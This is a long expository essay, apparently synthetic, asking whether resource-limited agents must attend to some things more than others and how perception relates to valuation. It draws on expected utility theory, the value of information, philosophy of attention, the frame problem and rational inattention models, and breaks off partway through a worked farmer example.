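# Whether Limited Agents Must Attend to Some Things More Than Others, and How Perception Relates to Valuation

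## What the question asks and the terms it uses

A resource-bounded agent is a person, animal, firm or machine whose information, computation, memory or time is too limited for it to consider everything relevant to its choices. All known agents are resource-bounded. Economists, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have studied how such agents divide their capacity, and two questions recur in their work. The first is whether a limited agent must give some states of the world, features or options more attention than others. The second is how an agent's perceptions and values depend on each other. The evidence ranges from theorems to field studies of markets, and words like "attention" and "need" mean different things in different fields.

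### The ideal agent and the limited one

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, describes an agent for which the question of attention never comes up. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, sets out its parts. There is a set of states, each a relevant way the world might be. Every state s has a probability p(s), and the probabilities sum to 1. A utility u(s, a) gives the worth of taking action a when the state is s. The agent may also receive an observation o, which is likelier in some states than in others. Bayes' rule then gives each state a new probability p(s | o), proportional to p(s) times the chance of observing o in that state. The agent takes the action a for which this sum is highest:

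Σₛ p(s | o) u(s, a)

The agent works out every state's share of the sum, even when the state is improbable and adds little, so unequal weights in the sum are not unequal attention. The agent needs unlimited and instant computation, but it doesn't have to know everything, because the probabilities account for its ignorance. Icard recalls an example from the statistician I. J. Good in which the ideal agent is offered a bet on the millionth digit of π. It must stake any sum on the right digit, because the digit follows from things it already knows. Some philosophers whom Icard cites conclude that deliberation would be a waste of time for an unbounded agent. The same would be true of attending to some things more than others.

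Real agents fall far short of this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's calculation that a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check just 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency, because there are about 1.4 × 10⁴² cases to check. (The encyclopedia calls the cases pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs. The larger number is 2¹⁴⁰, the number of ways to mark each belief true or false.) Human short-term memory holds about seven items by George Miller's 1956 count, and perhaps as few as four by later counts.

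Herbert Simon, the economist most closely associated with the idea of bounded rationality, described the resulting scarcity in a 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) excerpts at length. He used the example of his neighbours, who had bought their daughter a male and a female rabbit. As rabbits multiply, lettuce becomes scarce and has to be divided among them. Information likewise uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and people have to choose carefully what to attend to. Simon suggested that friends work out the full cost of their newspaper, including the time they spent reading it.

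This is a good argument that a limited agent has to allocate attention, but it does not show that the allocation has to be unequal. An agent could in principle spread its processing evenly over all the states it can represent.

To judge whether a limited agent would be mistaken to spread its attention evenly, we need a standard that such an agent could meet. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian propose one called bounded optimality. The value of a program is the expected utility of what happens when a particular machine runs it in the environments the machine will face. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program with the highest value among all those its machine can run. Perfect rationality requires the best conceivable mapping from observations to actions, even if no program on the machine could deliver it in time. For example, a chess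 program that always finds the optimal move can still lose because its clock runs out.

One of their examples has three decision procedures, with expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If the deadline is 6 seconds, the bounded-optimal program runs only the 5-second procedure, because the 7-second one would finish too late. Icard writes the same idea as V(π) = U(π) − C(π), where U is how well a program π performs and C is the cost of the resources it uses. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes a similar test for software agents, judging a decision by the information, time and resources available when the agent made it.

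An outside observer applies the standard. The agent need not calculate it, and would face a regress if it tried, because working out how best to spend effort also takes effort. Icard reports that Simon doubted that minds come close to any such optimum and thought their solutions to hard problems were somewhat arbitrary. His doubt matters because a theorem about the best limited agent describes a real animal only if evolution or learning has pushed the animal towards the optimum.

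### Attention structures, fixed and adjustable

An attention structure is an ordering or weighting inside an agent that gives some states, features or options more processing than others. The term is similar to the philosopher Sebastian Watzl's "priority structures", which rank the parts of current mental life. In The Brains Blog's *Earthworms, Google servers, and an important kind of freedom*, Watzl holds that attention is the activity of regulating these structures. The ranking can change while the parts stay the same. In The Brains Blog's *Structures of the Mind*, his example is a reader who switches from organising the visual scene around the text to organising it around the colour of the window.

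Watzl also counts a perfectly flat ranking, in which everything is equally central, as a structure, but the definition above does not. If it did, any agent with several things to rank would automatically have an attention structure, and the question would be largely settled by definition.

The inequality can be fixed or adjustable. Fixed weighting is built into the agent and stays the same in every situation, while adjustable weighting changes with the task or circumstances. The human eye has both. Its fixed weighting comes from the fovea, a small part of the retina that alone delivers fine detail; the rest of the visual field is much coarser than it seems to the person looking. Its adjustable weighting comes from quick eye movements, which point the fovea at whatever is of interest at the moment. Adjustment can be involuntary. Watzl mentions a phone that beeps in a cinema and pulls people's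 attention away from the film against their will. Salience is the degree to which a thing draws attention without any decision to attend to it.

Psychologists and economists often use "attention" more narrowly. *The Economics of Attention* (Loewenstein and Wojtowicz, 2023) defines it as the selective allocation of a scarce mental resource over which the agent could potentially exercise control. This definition covers eye movements but not the layout of the retina, which the agent cannot control. Proving that limited agents must treat states unequally therefore does not by itself prove that they must attend in this narrower sense. In neural networks, "attention" means a learned weighted mixing of internal vectors, which in its standard form does not ration processing.

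### What "need" can mean

The claim that limited agents need an attention structure could mean that they cannot avoid having one. It could also mean that the best limited agent has one, while others can act without one but do worse. Or it could mean that no agent could act without one, no matter how much time and memory it had.

The claim about all agents is the strongest. If it is true, limited agents cannot avoid an attention structure, and if they cannot avoid one, the best limited agent has one too. The reverse implications do not hold. Most of the mathematical work concerns the best limited agent, so it does not settle the two stronger claims.

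The claim that limited agents cannot avoid an attention structure looks false if taken literally. A machine that ignores its input and chooses actions by tossing a coin is about as limited as an agent can be, yet it treats every state of the world alike. One can reply that such a machine is not an agent, but then the conclusion depends on how one defines "agent". It is safer to claim that an agent that acts on what its senses register, and whose senses cannot register everything, will respond to some differences in the world and miss others. Human eyes, for example, detect wavelengths between roughly 400 and 700 nanometres but not infrared. However, sensory limits of this kind give an agent only a fixed weighting, not an adjustable one.

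Whether the best limited agent has an attention structure depends on its environment. If all states are equally likely, equally hard to tell apart, and all mistakes are equally harmful, attending more to one state than to others may not help. Results of this kind therefore always depend on assumptions about how likely states are, how much mistakes matter, or how hard states are to tell apart, and these assumptions deserve as much scrutiny as the conclusion.

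The strongest claim also has defenders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Attention* describes a "selection-for-action" tradition that goes back to 1987 papers by Odmar Neumann and Alan Allport. On this view, coherent action alone requires an agent to select among sources of information and among things to do with them. This holds even when the agent is solving a puzzle in its head, where the body imposes no limit, and more processing power would not remove the need. The ideal agent of expected utility theory seems to be a counterexample, since it weighs everything and still acts. Whether it is one depends largely on whether ending up with one action already counts as selection, or whether selection requires processing some things more than others along the way.

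### How perception and valuation relate

Perception turns input from the world into the internal representation on which an agent acts. Valuation assigns worth to states, outcomes or options. The two are separate in an ideal agent because the rule that produces its beliefs, p(s | o), does not use utilities. Two ideal agents with the same prior probabilities and the same observation therefore end up with the same beliefs, even if they want different things. In limited agents, this separation can break down in several ways that are easy to confuse.

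Value can guide what an agent perceives. In Watzl's example, a bumblebee discriminates the colour of flowers more finely when it can expect a large nectar reward for getting the colour right, and less finely when a spider is nearby. The bee perceives colour in both cases, but how sharply it does so depends on what is at stake.

The precision of perception can also influence valuation. The following example is adapted from Liang's (2022) lecture notes, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*. Suppose the worth of options follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the agent reads the worth of one option through a noisy instrument. The agent's best estimate is then its reading divided by (1 + the variance of the noise). A reading of 2 becomes an estimate of 1 if the noise has variance 1, and an estimate of 0.5 if the noise has variance 3. The agent values the same option half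 as much with the worse instrument, even though its reading and tastes are unchanged.

Finally, percepts can encode value itself. Suppose a thermometer's dial showed only "safe" and "unsafe" instead of degrees. Freezing and scorching would both read "unsafe", so nobody could recover the temperature from the dial. An agent with such a percept may do very well as long as its goals match the dial, but if it wanted to store ice cream, it couldn't use the dial to tell whether a place was cold enough.

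These are separate hypotheses that need separate evidence. An experiment in which people see a target more sharply when it brings a large reward supports the idea that value guides perception, but it does not show whether anyone perceives in units of worth.

### The value of information

The value of information connects the two questions, because it gives a reason to look harder at one thing than at another, and the reason depends on what the agent wants. It is the amount by which a signal is expected to improve the best available choice, before anyone counts the signal's cost. In Liang's version, with the notation used above:

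V = E[ maxₐ E[u(s, a) | o] ] − maxₐ E[u(s, a)]

The first term is the agent's expected payoff when it sees the signal o and then chooses the best action. The second is its expected payoff when it chooses the best action without seeing o.

Liang illustrates the formula with two equally likely states and two actions, where the agent earns 1 if its action matches the state and 0 otherwise. Without a signal, the agent earns 1/2 on average. A signal that is correct with probability q > 1/2 raises the average to q, so its value is q − 1/2, or 0.3 when q = 0.8.

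Now suppose the first state has probability 0.9 and the signal is the same. Without the signal, the agent takes the first action and earns 0.9. If the signal points to the first state, the probability of that state rises to about 0.97. If it points to the second, the probability falls sharply, to about 0.69, but the first action is still better. The agent takes the first action whatever the signal shows and still earns 0.9, so the signal is worth nothing. It would have to be right more than 90 per cent of the time to be worth anything, and at 95 per cent it would be worth 0.05. *Strategic Information Exchange* (2010) describes the same situation in a game, where one player's information has no value to a second player who already holds stronger evidence.

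The pattern is general. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) proves that a signal has zero value exactly when the action that was best beforehand remains a best action after every possible signal. This is because an agent's updated beliefs, averaged over all possible signals, equal its original beliefs. Keeping the original action therefore earns the same on average as it would without the signal, so any gain must come from switching actions.

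Higher stakes can make the worthless signal valuable. Suppose the probabilities remain 0.9 and 0.1 and the signal is still 80 per cent accurate, but a correct match in the rare state now yields 10. Without the signal, the agent now takes the second action and expects 1.0. Following the signal, it expects 0.72 from the common state and 0.8 from the rare one, for a total of 1.52, so the signal is worth 0.52. The signal's value has changed only because the payoffs have, since it moves the agent's beliefs exactly as far as before.

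A signal can also carry information about the state and still be worthless. In one of Liang's exercises, the agent faces two equally likely states and has already seen a signal that is right three times in four. A second, independent signal of the same quality adds nothing. If the two agree, the agent takes the action it would have taken anyway, and if they disagree, the states are equally likely again, so it gains nothing by switching. Which states are worth distinguishing depends on the task. *Selling supplemental information* (2025) gives a case with three states and two actions, where one action is best in the first two states and the other is best in the third. A signal that reveals only whether the state is the third is as useful as one that reveals the exact state. If the payoffs change so that a different pair of states shares a best action, that signal may become a poor one.

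If looking at signals uses no resources, an ideal agent may as well look at all of them, since it can always ignore what it learns and V is never negative. If looking does use resources, the agent does better to look at signals whose V exceeds the value of the resources used, and V can differ greatly between signals. V is also an upper bound, and a limited agent may gain less from a signal. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), which defines the value of information in the same way, notes that no agent restricted to a signal can do better than a perfectly rational user of that signal.

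Two related quantities are easy to confuse with V. Mutual information is the expected reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from learning another. It does not depend on payoffs, so the 80 per cent signal has the same positive mutual information with the state whether the signal is worth 0 or 0.52. The value of computation applies the reasoning behind V to thinking. It is the expected improvement in the choice from one more step of thought, minus the payoff lost by taking that step.

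## Philosophical arguments that any agent must select

The value of information gives a limited agent a reason to look harder at some things than at others, but an agent could ignore that reason and just do worse. Several philosophers and psychologists have argued that agents cannot avoid being selective. Some argue from the limits of the brain, some from the need to settle on one action, and some from the impossibility of thinking everything over before attending to anything.

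### The argument from limited capacity

The modern version comes from experiments on hearing. In 1953 Colin Cherry played two streams of speech through headphones, one to each ear, and asked people to repeat one of them aloud. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they could do this but could report little about the other stream beyond features such as pitch and loudness. In 1958 Donald Broadbent explained such results with an idea from telephone engineering, that every channel has a limited capacity. He proposed that the brain has two systems in series. The first has a large capacity and registers the simple physical features of everything that reaches the ears. The second works out what the sounds mean, and its capacity is so small that most of what the first system registers never reaches it.

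The argument is that the senses deliver more than the brain can fully process, and what it does not fully process cannot guide behaviour in any detail, so the brain must process some things at the expense of others. Many scientists still reason this way. Buschman and Kastner (2015, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) wrote that prioritising is "necessary because the brain is a limited capacity information system". *On Attention Mechanisms for AGI Architectures* (Helgason, Nivel and Thórisson, 2012) applies the argument to machines. It calls attention mechanisms "an absolute necessity" because any moderately complex environment is likely to produce far more information than a machine can process in real time. It adds that a machine that attended only to what bears on its goals would often miss unexpected events, while one that only reacted to events could not carry out a task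 with several steps.

Psychologists spent decades trying to locate the bottleneck. In 1959 Neville Moray found that people repeating one stream of speech could notice their own name in another, which suggests that the brain extracts some meaning from speech it is not attending to. Deutsch and Deutsch proposed in 1963 that the brain works out the meaning of everything and then selects only what reaches awareness and memory. Their proposal put selection too late, since attention changes activity even in the lateral geniculate nuclei, which relay signals from the eye to the visual cortex. The capacity argument does not depend on where the bottleneck is, because a bottleneck at any stage would keep some information from further processing.

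A more serious difficulty is that a limited agent could spread its processing evenly, which was also a problem for Simon's point about scarce attention. The argument needs a further premise, that thin processing of everything serves the agent worse than full processing of a few things. This is plausible for speech, since someone who catches every other word of two conversations will probably follow neither. But the premise is about which allocation benefits the agent more, a question economists study with models of costly information.

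Ulric Neisser and his collaborators challenged the limit in the 1970s by training people to do two demanding tasks together, such as reading a story while writing down dictated words. With enough practice, people did both without much interference. Neisser concluded that the bottleneck must often lie in coordinating behaviour and not in processing information. For example, eyes cannot point in two directions, and one hand cannot throw a ball and write at the same time. The experiments are good evidence against a fixed limit of one demanding task at a time, but weaker evidence against there being any limit, because practice may reduce how much capacity each task uses.

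Watzl argues on The Brains Blog that greater capacity increases the need for attention, whereas the capacity argument implies that it reduces it. If attention existed to protect small brains from too much information, earthworms would need it far more than people do, as the psychologist Gary Lupyan points out. But according to Watzl, earthworms have no attention, and the drawback is that they react to the same stimulus in the same way every time. A person whose working memory held 400 items instead of about four would have an even greater need to set priorities.

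The earthworm is a weaker counterexample than it looks. How much an agent has to leave out depends on the gap between what its senses deliver and what it can process, and an earthworm's senses deliver little. An earthworm also has a fixed weighting, because its nervous system responds to some differences in the soil and misses others. It seems unable to adjust this weighting, but limited capacity does not by itself explain why any animal can.

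Selection can also arise where capacity is plentiful, because a well-organised competition always produces a winner, however many competitors there are and however able they are. In Desimone and Duncan's 1995 "biased competition" model, stimuli compete to drive the brain's responses, and the current task influences which ones win. Henry describes some of the evidence in *Attention as Selection for Action*. When two stimuli fall within the region to which a visual neuron responds, one that would excite it strongly and one that would excite it weakly, the neuron fires at an intermediate rate. If the animal then attends to one stimulus in order to act on it, the neuron fires as if only that one were present.

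These recordings show that processing follows the task, but not what the competition is for. Desimone continued to describe it as a way of coping with limited capacity. In *No one knows what attention is*, Hommel and colleagues instead treat selectivity as a design feature that evolved in sensorimotor systems with many channels, and what people call attention as one of its by-products.

### Selection for action

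In an old fable, Buridan's donkey stands exactly halfway between two identical bales of hay. It can see both perfectly well, but it can't walk to both, and unless something tips it towards one it will starve. The philosopher Wayne Wu uses the donkey to introduce what he calls the many-many problem. An agent perceives many things and could respond to each in many ways. With ten objects in view and five things to do with each, there are already fifty pairings of object and response. In outline, his argument is this:

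1. An agent that acts has several inputs that could guide it and several responses that it could make.
2. It acts only if an input comes to guide a response while the other pairings do not go ahead.
3. An agent that selects an input to guide its response is attending to that input.
4. So every action involves attention.

None of these steps depends on limited capacity, which affects how experiments on distraction can be interpreted. *How the deployment of visual attention modulates auditory distraction* contrasts two interpretations of the interference that irrelevant sounds cause. On the capacity view, interference reveals the stage at which processing capacity runs short. On the selection-for-action view of Neumann and Allport, interference is a by-product of the processes that select what to act on. Distractibility alone is consistent with both views.

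The argument depends heavily on its third step, that selecting something for a task is enough for attending to it. In *Attention as Selection for Action Defended*, Wu supports this step by pointing to how psychologists work. They tell people to repeat a particular voice or report on a particular location, and they assume that people attend to whatever they select in order to follow the instruction. That paper defends only this step, while Wu's *Action always involves attention* (2019) defends the full conclusion.

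Denis Buehler offers an experiment as a counterexample. When people watch a rapid series of images and spot one target, they often miss a second target that comes soon after, which psychologists call the attentional blink. Joo and colleagues found in 2009 that people could still judge which of two groups of circles had the larger average size when the groups appeared during the blink. Buehler concludes that people selected the average for report without attending to it. Wu replies that the experimenters ruled out only focused attention, and that people made the judgment with attention distributed over the circles.

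Wu's reading of the experiment seems right, but if distributed attention counts as attention, an agent can select for action without processing any one circle more than the others. The ideal agent of expected utility theory is the extreme case, since it weighs everything and still acts. The many-many problem shows that an agent has to select among actions. The need to process inputs unequally follows only if some of them, not all, guide what the agent does.

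Other critics deny that every action involves a selection. Carolyn Jennings and Bence Nanay point to movements that are almost reflexes, such as jumping in surprise or squirming in disgust, where the stimulus seems to produce the movement directly. Wu answers that they have misunderstood what he means by a pure reflex, and that an agent can select in advance, linking the response to the stimulus before it arrives. This answer risks making the thesis impossible to refute, because any apparent exception would be either a reflex, and so not an action, or an action whose selection took place earlier.

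Watzl offers habit as a counterexample. A man coming home may pick the right key from a full ring while his mind is entirely on a phone call, so he has chosen among alternatives, but apparently without attention. Wu replies that the evidence on habits shows only that deliberate or focused attention is missing, and that attention can work automatically and escape introspection. Laura Bickel develops this reply in *Why the performance of habit requires attention* (2024). Attention depends on people's present aims, how striking a stimulus is, and their past dealings with similar things. Bickel argues that a habitual action requires those past dealings to bias the selection.

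Bickel's reply is stronger than simply appealing to hidden attention, because Bickel identifies an influence that experiments can test for. It also makes the conclusion more modest, because a bias that builds up over hundreds of repetitions changes much more slowly than the agent's situation, and so lies somewhere between adjustable and fixed weighting.

Henry argues that if selecting is an action, it must involve an earlier act of selecting, and so on without end, but if it is a reflex, the agent plays no part in it. Wu can avoid this dilemma by treating selection as part of an action rather than a separate act, much as closing the hand is part of catching a ball. Henry objects that this rules out attending to something for its own sake, and suggests giving up the claim that attention guides every action.

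### The regress of deciding what to attend to

Watzl, in *The Rationality of Salience*, turns a similar regress into an argument for attention. Imagine a student who is reading for an exam when a noise starts outside. She could ask herself whether to go on reading, and weigh the exam against the chance of a fire. But she has countless other beliefs that might bear on the matter, about lunch, the weather and the state of her chair. Something brought the exam and the fire to mind before she weighed them. Watzl's reasoning goes roughly as follows:

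1. At any moment an agent either lets salience direct its attention or directs its attention itself.
2. To direct its attention rationally, it must assess its reasons for attending to one thing or another.
3. To assess a reason, it must already attend to that reason to some degree.
4. An agent that had to base all its attention on reasons could therefore never begin.
5. So any agent that acts relies at some point on a default that it has not reasoned its way to.

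Watzl then concludes that since agents cannot do without salience, reason cannot require them to, so they are entitled to attend to what is salient unless they have reasons not to. One might object that this is only an excuse, since an unavoidable default can still be a bad one. Watzl answers with Hans Reichenbach's parable of a blind man lost in the mountains, who feels a path with his stick and follows it because, if there is any way out, this is how he will find it. The parable shows why it is reasonable for the man to follow the path, but he still has no evidence about where it goes. For evidence that salience is a good guide, Watzl relies on a separate argument that the salience system's function is to direct attention to whatever most needs it.

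According to Watzl, the regress would arise even for an agent who had vast knowledge and thought extremely fast. If the student knew which considerations matter in which situations, that knowledge would be one more item in her memory, and she would need to know that it was relevant now.

This is hard to reconcile with the ideal agent, which never has to ask what is relevant because irrelevant facts do not change its ranking of actions. The agent does rely on a rule it has not reasoned its way to, that of maximising expected utility, but the rule does not direct its attention to some states over others.

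The claim that an agent has only two ways to direct its attention also describes a particular kind of mind. Watzl takes it from a psychological theory in which a partly self-contained system marks things as salient and executive control can override that system, and he presents the argument as applying to agents built this way. A machine could instead examine items in the order it stored them, or at random. Either method would stop the regress, and given enough time the machine would treat every item alike. If time ran out halfway, the items examined first would get more processing than the rest, but because of the time limit, not the regress.

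### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes met a related difficulty in artificial intelligence in 1969, when they were trying to describe actions in formal logic so that a computer could work out the consequences. They found that they had to state what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. To prove that one person could telephone another, they had to add that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, a program might need nearly 100,000 such statements. This was the original frame problem, and logicians have since largely solved it with compact rules under which everything stays the same unless an action changes it.

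Philosophers took up a broader version of the problem, asking how an agent can find what is relevant without checking everything it knows. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a robot that must fetch its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, and the robot pulls the wagon out without inferring that the bomb will come too. The designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its plans, but the bomb explodes just after the robot has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. They teach a third to separate relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. It stays outside the room, working through thousands of consequences and ignoring each one it finds irrelevant, until the bomb goes off.

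The third robot resembles Watzl's student, because its knowledge of what is relevant gives it more to work through. But Dennett's robots fail because they run out of time, and a fast enough robot would finish its list and save the battery. Watzl's agent is supposed to be unable to start. The frame problem therefore supports a conclusion only about resource-bounded agents, but that conclusion is firmer because it doesn't depend on the doubtful claim that unlimited agents would also be stuck.

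Jerry Fodor argued in 1983 that perceptual systems avoid the problem because they are "encapsulated", meaning that each uses a small store of information and has no access to the rest of what the agent knows. General reasoning cannot avoid it this way, because almost any fact might be relevant to any other. Watzl borrows the idea and holds that the salience system is partly encapsulated. This would explain why a pop-up window attracts the attention of someone who knows it is worthless, and how a default can work quickly. It does not explain how a system with so little information picks out what matters as often as it does.

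### An agent that looks everything up

Some simple agents seem to be exceptions to all these arguments. One example is a machine that chooses its actions from a fixed table, which lists an action for every possible input. It weighs no reasons, so the regress never starts, and it handles every input with the same kind of look-up.

*(At)tending to Your Needs*, a draft paper on the function of attention, accepts that a creature whose behaviour is fixed by a lookup table would neither need attention nor be able to have it. The paper holds that attention becomes necessary once a creature can respond to the same stimulus in different ways. But the table's inputs could include the agent's hunger, current task and recent past. In one row, a hungry animal that sees food eats it. In another, the animal has also just heard a predator, and it hides. A table with enough rows could make behaviour as flexible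 as anyone likes, so flexible behaviour does not by itself require unequal processing.

As with the coin-tossing machine, denying that the table is an agent would only settle the matter by definition. A better reply is that no physical agent could store the table. Even with only 100 on-off inputs, it would need 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The agent would have to merge rows and treat some different situations as the same, which is at least a fixed weighting. This reply works, but it depends on limited memory, and the arguments from selection for action and from the regress were both meant to show that agents must select even without such limits.

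### Attention as an ordering by priority

Watzl's arguments are part of his wider theory of priority structures. On The Brains Blog, he compares the mind to a newspaper in which thoughts, perceptions and feelings are the stories, and attention is the layout that puts one on the front page and another at the back. The theory's basic relation, "has at least as much priority as", holds between a person's current mental states. One state has strict priority over another if the first has at least as much priority as the second, but not vice versa. The relation covers looking, thinking and feeling, since one sight can have priority over another and a worry can have priority over a perception.

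Unlike a filter, which discards whatever it does not let through, a priority structure keeps low-priority states in the mind. This is useful to Watzl's bumblebee, which must be ready to abandon a flower if a spider moves closer. On this theory, agents need attention because they have many mental states at once, not because they lack room for them. Watzl considers working memory's small capacity an advantage because it limits how many things can have top priority, and giving everything top priority would amount to not prioritising at all.

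Silins, reviewing Watzl's book *Structuring Mind* under the same title, objects that the theory's basic relation, priority, has no definition. Watzl defends leaving it undefined on the grounds that people also use the concept of knowledge without being able to define it. Silins answers that "priority" is a technical term here, since someone who procrastinates by attending to a trivial task is not prioritising that task in the ordinary sense. The theory also fits badly when a sudden bang seizes someone's attention, because it is unclear whether the person has prioritised anything.

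Silins also notes that Watzl allows priorities to run in a circle. A person might put work before friends, friends before workouts, and workouts before work. Amounts of processing cannot be ordered this way, because if one amount is larger than a second and the second is larger than a third, the third cannot be larger than the first. So if circular priorities are possible, priority cannot simply be the amount of processing that a state gets. Recordings that show the brain processing one stimulus more than another would then be evidence for an attention structure, but not direct evidence for a priority structure in Watzl's sense.

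### Whether the default must be evaluative

Suppose an agent does need a default. Ronald de Sousa argued in 1987 that emotion supplies it. People can use logic to work out what follows from their beliefs, but "no logic determines salience", so something else must determine what they notice and inquire into. For example, a frightened person notices the exits and can then reason about which one to use. On this view, emotions are an essential part of rational agency.

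Watzl agrees that something must settle what people notice but denies that it has to be emotion. Any system that restricts what the agent considers will stop the regress, whether or not it represents anything as good or bad. Watzl also denies that salience feels like an evaluation. When a fly circles someone's head, it does not seem to the person that there is a good reason to attend to the fly. He thinks the experience is closer to a command to focus on it.

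Watzl is right that even an arbitrary default, such as alphabetical order, would stop the regress. De Sousa's view is more plausible as an answer to the separate question of what kind of default serves an agent well. An agent that attended to things in alphabetical order would notice a cliff before a tiger even when the tiger was closer. A useful default has to track what matters to the agent, which connects it with value.

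But a system can track value without representing it. Evolution may have made sudden movements salient because animals that ignored them tended to die, and an animal can startle without judging anything to be dangerous. Watzl's own salience system changes with past rewards, so value shapes it even if its output is only a command. *(At)tending to Your Needs* similarly holds that the function of attention is to serve a creature's needs, and that a creature can have a need without any motive to meet it.

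Some theories of the brain suggest a default for attention that has no obvious connection to value. In these theories, the brain constantly predicts its input, and the senses supply only the errors in its predictions. The brain weights each error by how precise it expects the signal to be. A precise signal has little random variation, even if it is consistently wrong, like a steady clock set to the wrong time. Jakob Hohwy, a philosopher who defends this view, writes that "attention is nothing but precision optimization in hierarchical inference".

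Ventriloquism shows how the weighting works. Suppose a puppet's moving mouth is straight ahead and the voice comes from 10 degrees to the side. If the noise in vision has variance 1 and the noise in hearing has variance 4, the best weights are proportional to 1 and 1/4, so vision gets 0.8 and hearing gets 0.2. The voice then seems to come from 2 degrees to the side. If fog raises the variance of vision to 16, the weights swap and the voice seems to come from 8 degrees. An agent with unlimited capacity would use the same weights, because they give the most accurate estimate. But it would process both signals in full, so unequal weights of this kind are not an attention structure.

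Ransom and colleagues object that the theory has trouble explaining some voluntary attention. People can decide to listen to a faint voice in a noisy room because they care about what it says, even though they expect a poor signal. The philosopher Andy Clark has replied that the theory can explain such cases if voluntary attention comes from beliefs and not from desires. If he is right, expected precision might direct attention without valuation. However, precision alone is a poor guide to where to look, because a blank wall gives a very steady signal but watching it doesn't help an animal find food.

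## Proofs from costly information: rational inattention

The argument from limited capacity also needed the premise that an agent does worse by processing everything superficially than by processing a few things well. Rational inattention, a theory from economics, lets us calculate when this premise holds. In this theory, agents choose what to learn to maximise expected utility minus the cost of information. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) modelled such an agent as a communication channel with limited capacity, like a telephone line, to explain why prices and spending react so slowly to publicly available news.

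### The model

In this literature, x usually stands for the state, y for the action and U(y, x) for the utility. The agent knows the probability distribution over states, g(x), but not which state it is in. It first chooses how likely each signal is in each state, which determines what it can learn. It then sees a signal, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The agent can choose any signals, so it can learn about one part of the world in detail and nothing about another.

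Two signals that lead to the same action are wasteful, because the agent pays to tell them apart and then does nothing with the difference. The best agent therefore has just one signal for each action it ever takes. This makes it possible to leave the signals out and describe the whole strategy with a table f(x, y), which gives the probability that the state is x and the agent does y. The agent chooses the table that maximises

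Σ f(x, y) U(y, x) − λ I(x; y)

where the sum runs over all pairs of states and actions. The entries for each state must add up to g(x), since the agent cannot change how likely the states are. I(x; y) is the mutual information between state and action, and λ is its price. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) describes λ as the payoff a person gives up for each unit of information, and lets it differ between situations, because clearly organised information takes less effort to use.

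The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where the sum runs over the probabilities of the states. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, so two equally likely states have an entropy of 1 bit and four have 2 bits. Mutual information is then the entropy of the state before the agent looks, minus the entropy it expects to remain afterwards:

I(x; y) = H(x) − E[H(x | y)]

For example, a signal that is right 80 per cent of the time about two equally likely states reduces the entropy from 1 bit to about 0.72 bits, so it carries about 0.28 bits. If the agent does the same thing in every state, the mutual information is zero and so is the cost. The formulas below use natural logarithms, whose unit, the nat, is about 1.44 bits.

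In 2015 Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out how the best agent behaves when it has a finite list of actions. Suppose it takes action i slightly more often in state x. It gains U(i, x), but its behaviour now depends more closely on the state, which costs an extra λ log[P(i | x)/P(i)]. Here P(i | x) is how often it takes action i in state x, and P(i) is how often it takes it overall. At the optimum, the gain minus the cost must be equal for all the actions it uses in that state, since otherwise it could do better by taking one more often and another less. Rearranging gives the choice rule

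P(i | x) = P(i) exp(U(i, x)/λ) / Σⱼ P(j) exp(U(j, x)/λ)

The agent makes mistakes at random, but it makes worse mistakes less often. If all the P(i) are equal, they cancel out and leave the logit rule, which economists have long used to model choices between products or ways of travelling. Otherwise, the P(i) bias the choice towards actions that looked good before the agent learned anything, so economists call the result a biased logit.

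Liang's agent, which earns 1 for matching one of two equally likely states, would match the state 73 per cent of the time when λ = 1, 88 per cent when λ = 0.5 and 98 per cent when λ = 0.25. If one of the states has probability 0.9, the agent learns nothing unless λ is below about 0.455. At that value of λ, an agent facing equally likely states would choose 90 per cent accuracy, which is the accuracy a signal must exceed to be useful when one state has probability 0.9.

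### What the model implies about perception and value

The ideal agent's utilities have no effect on its beliefs. In this model they do, because two agents with the same prior beliefs but different goals choose different signals and end up believing different things. Utilities affect only which signals the agent chooses. It still interprets those signals by Bayes' rule, so it has no tendency to believe what it would like to be true.

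Since the best agent has one signal per action, each signal amounts to a recommendation for an action. An agent choosing between two options learns only which is probably better, because finding out by how much would take more information and wouldn't change its choice. Its percepts resemble the thermometer dial that shows only "safe" and "unsafe". This result depends on the agent using what it learns for one decision. An agent that expected to use the same observation again for a different purpose would gather more detail. In versions of the model that run over time, the agent also attends to things that don't affect its present payoff if they help it predict what will matter later.

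The choice rule contains utilities only in the form U/λ, where λ is the unit cost of information, so doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving that cost. This makes choices hard to interpret: a woman who picks an apple on some days and an orange on others may find it hard to see which is better, or she may like them almost equally. In *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, Caplin (2016) traces the problem to a 1960 paper by Block and Marschak, who called the two causes "perceptibility" and "desirability". He recommends recording the true state each time people choose, so that researchers can see how choices vary with it.

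### How much attention each thing gets

The clearest results come from a case in which the loss from a mistake is proportional to the square of the mistake. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, solve it for a manager who sets a price, but a farmer watering a field is easier to picture. Let x be how much drier than usual the soil is, and suppose x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². The farmer chooses y, how much more water than usual to give. The ideal y is ax, where a is the extra water the crop needs per unit of dryness. Her loss is r(ax − y)², where r sets how much mistakes matter.

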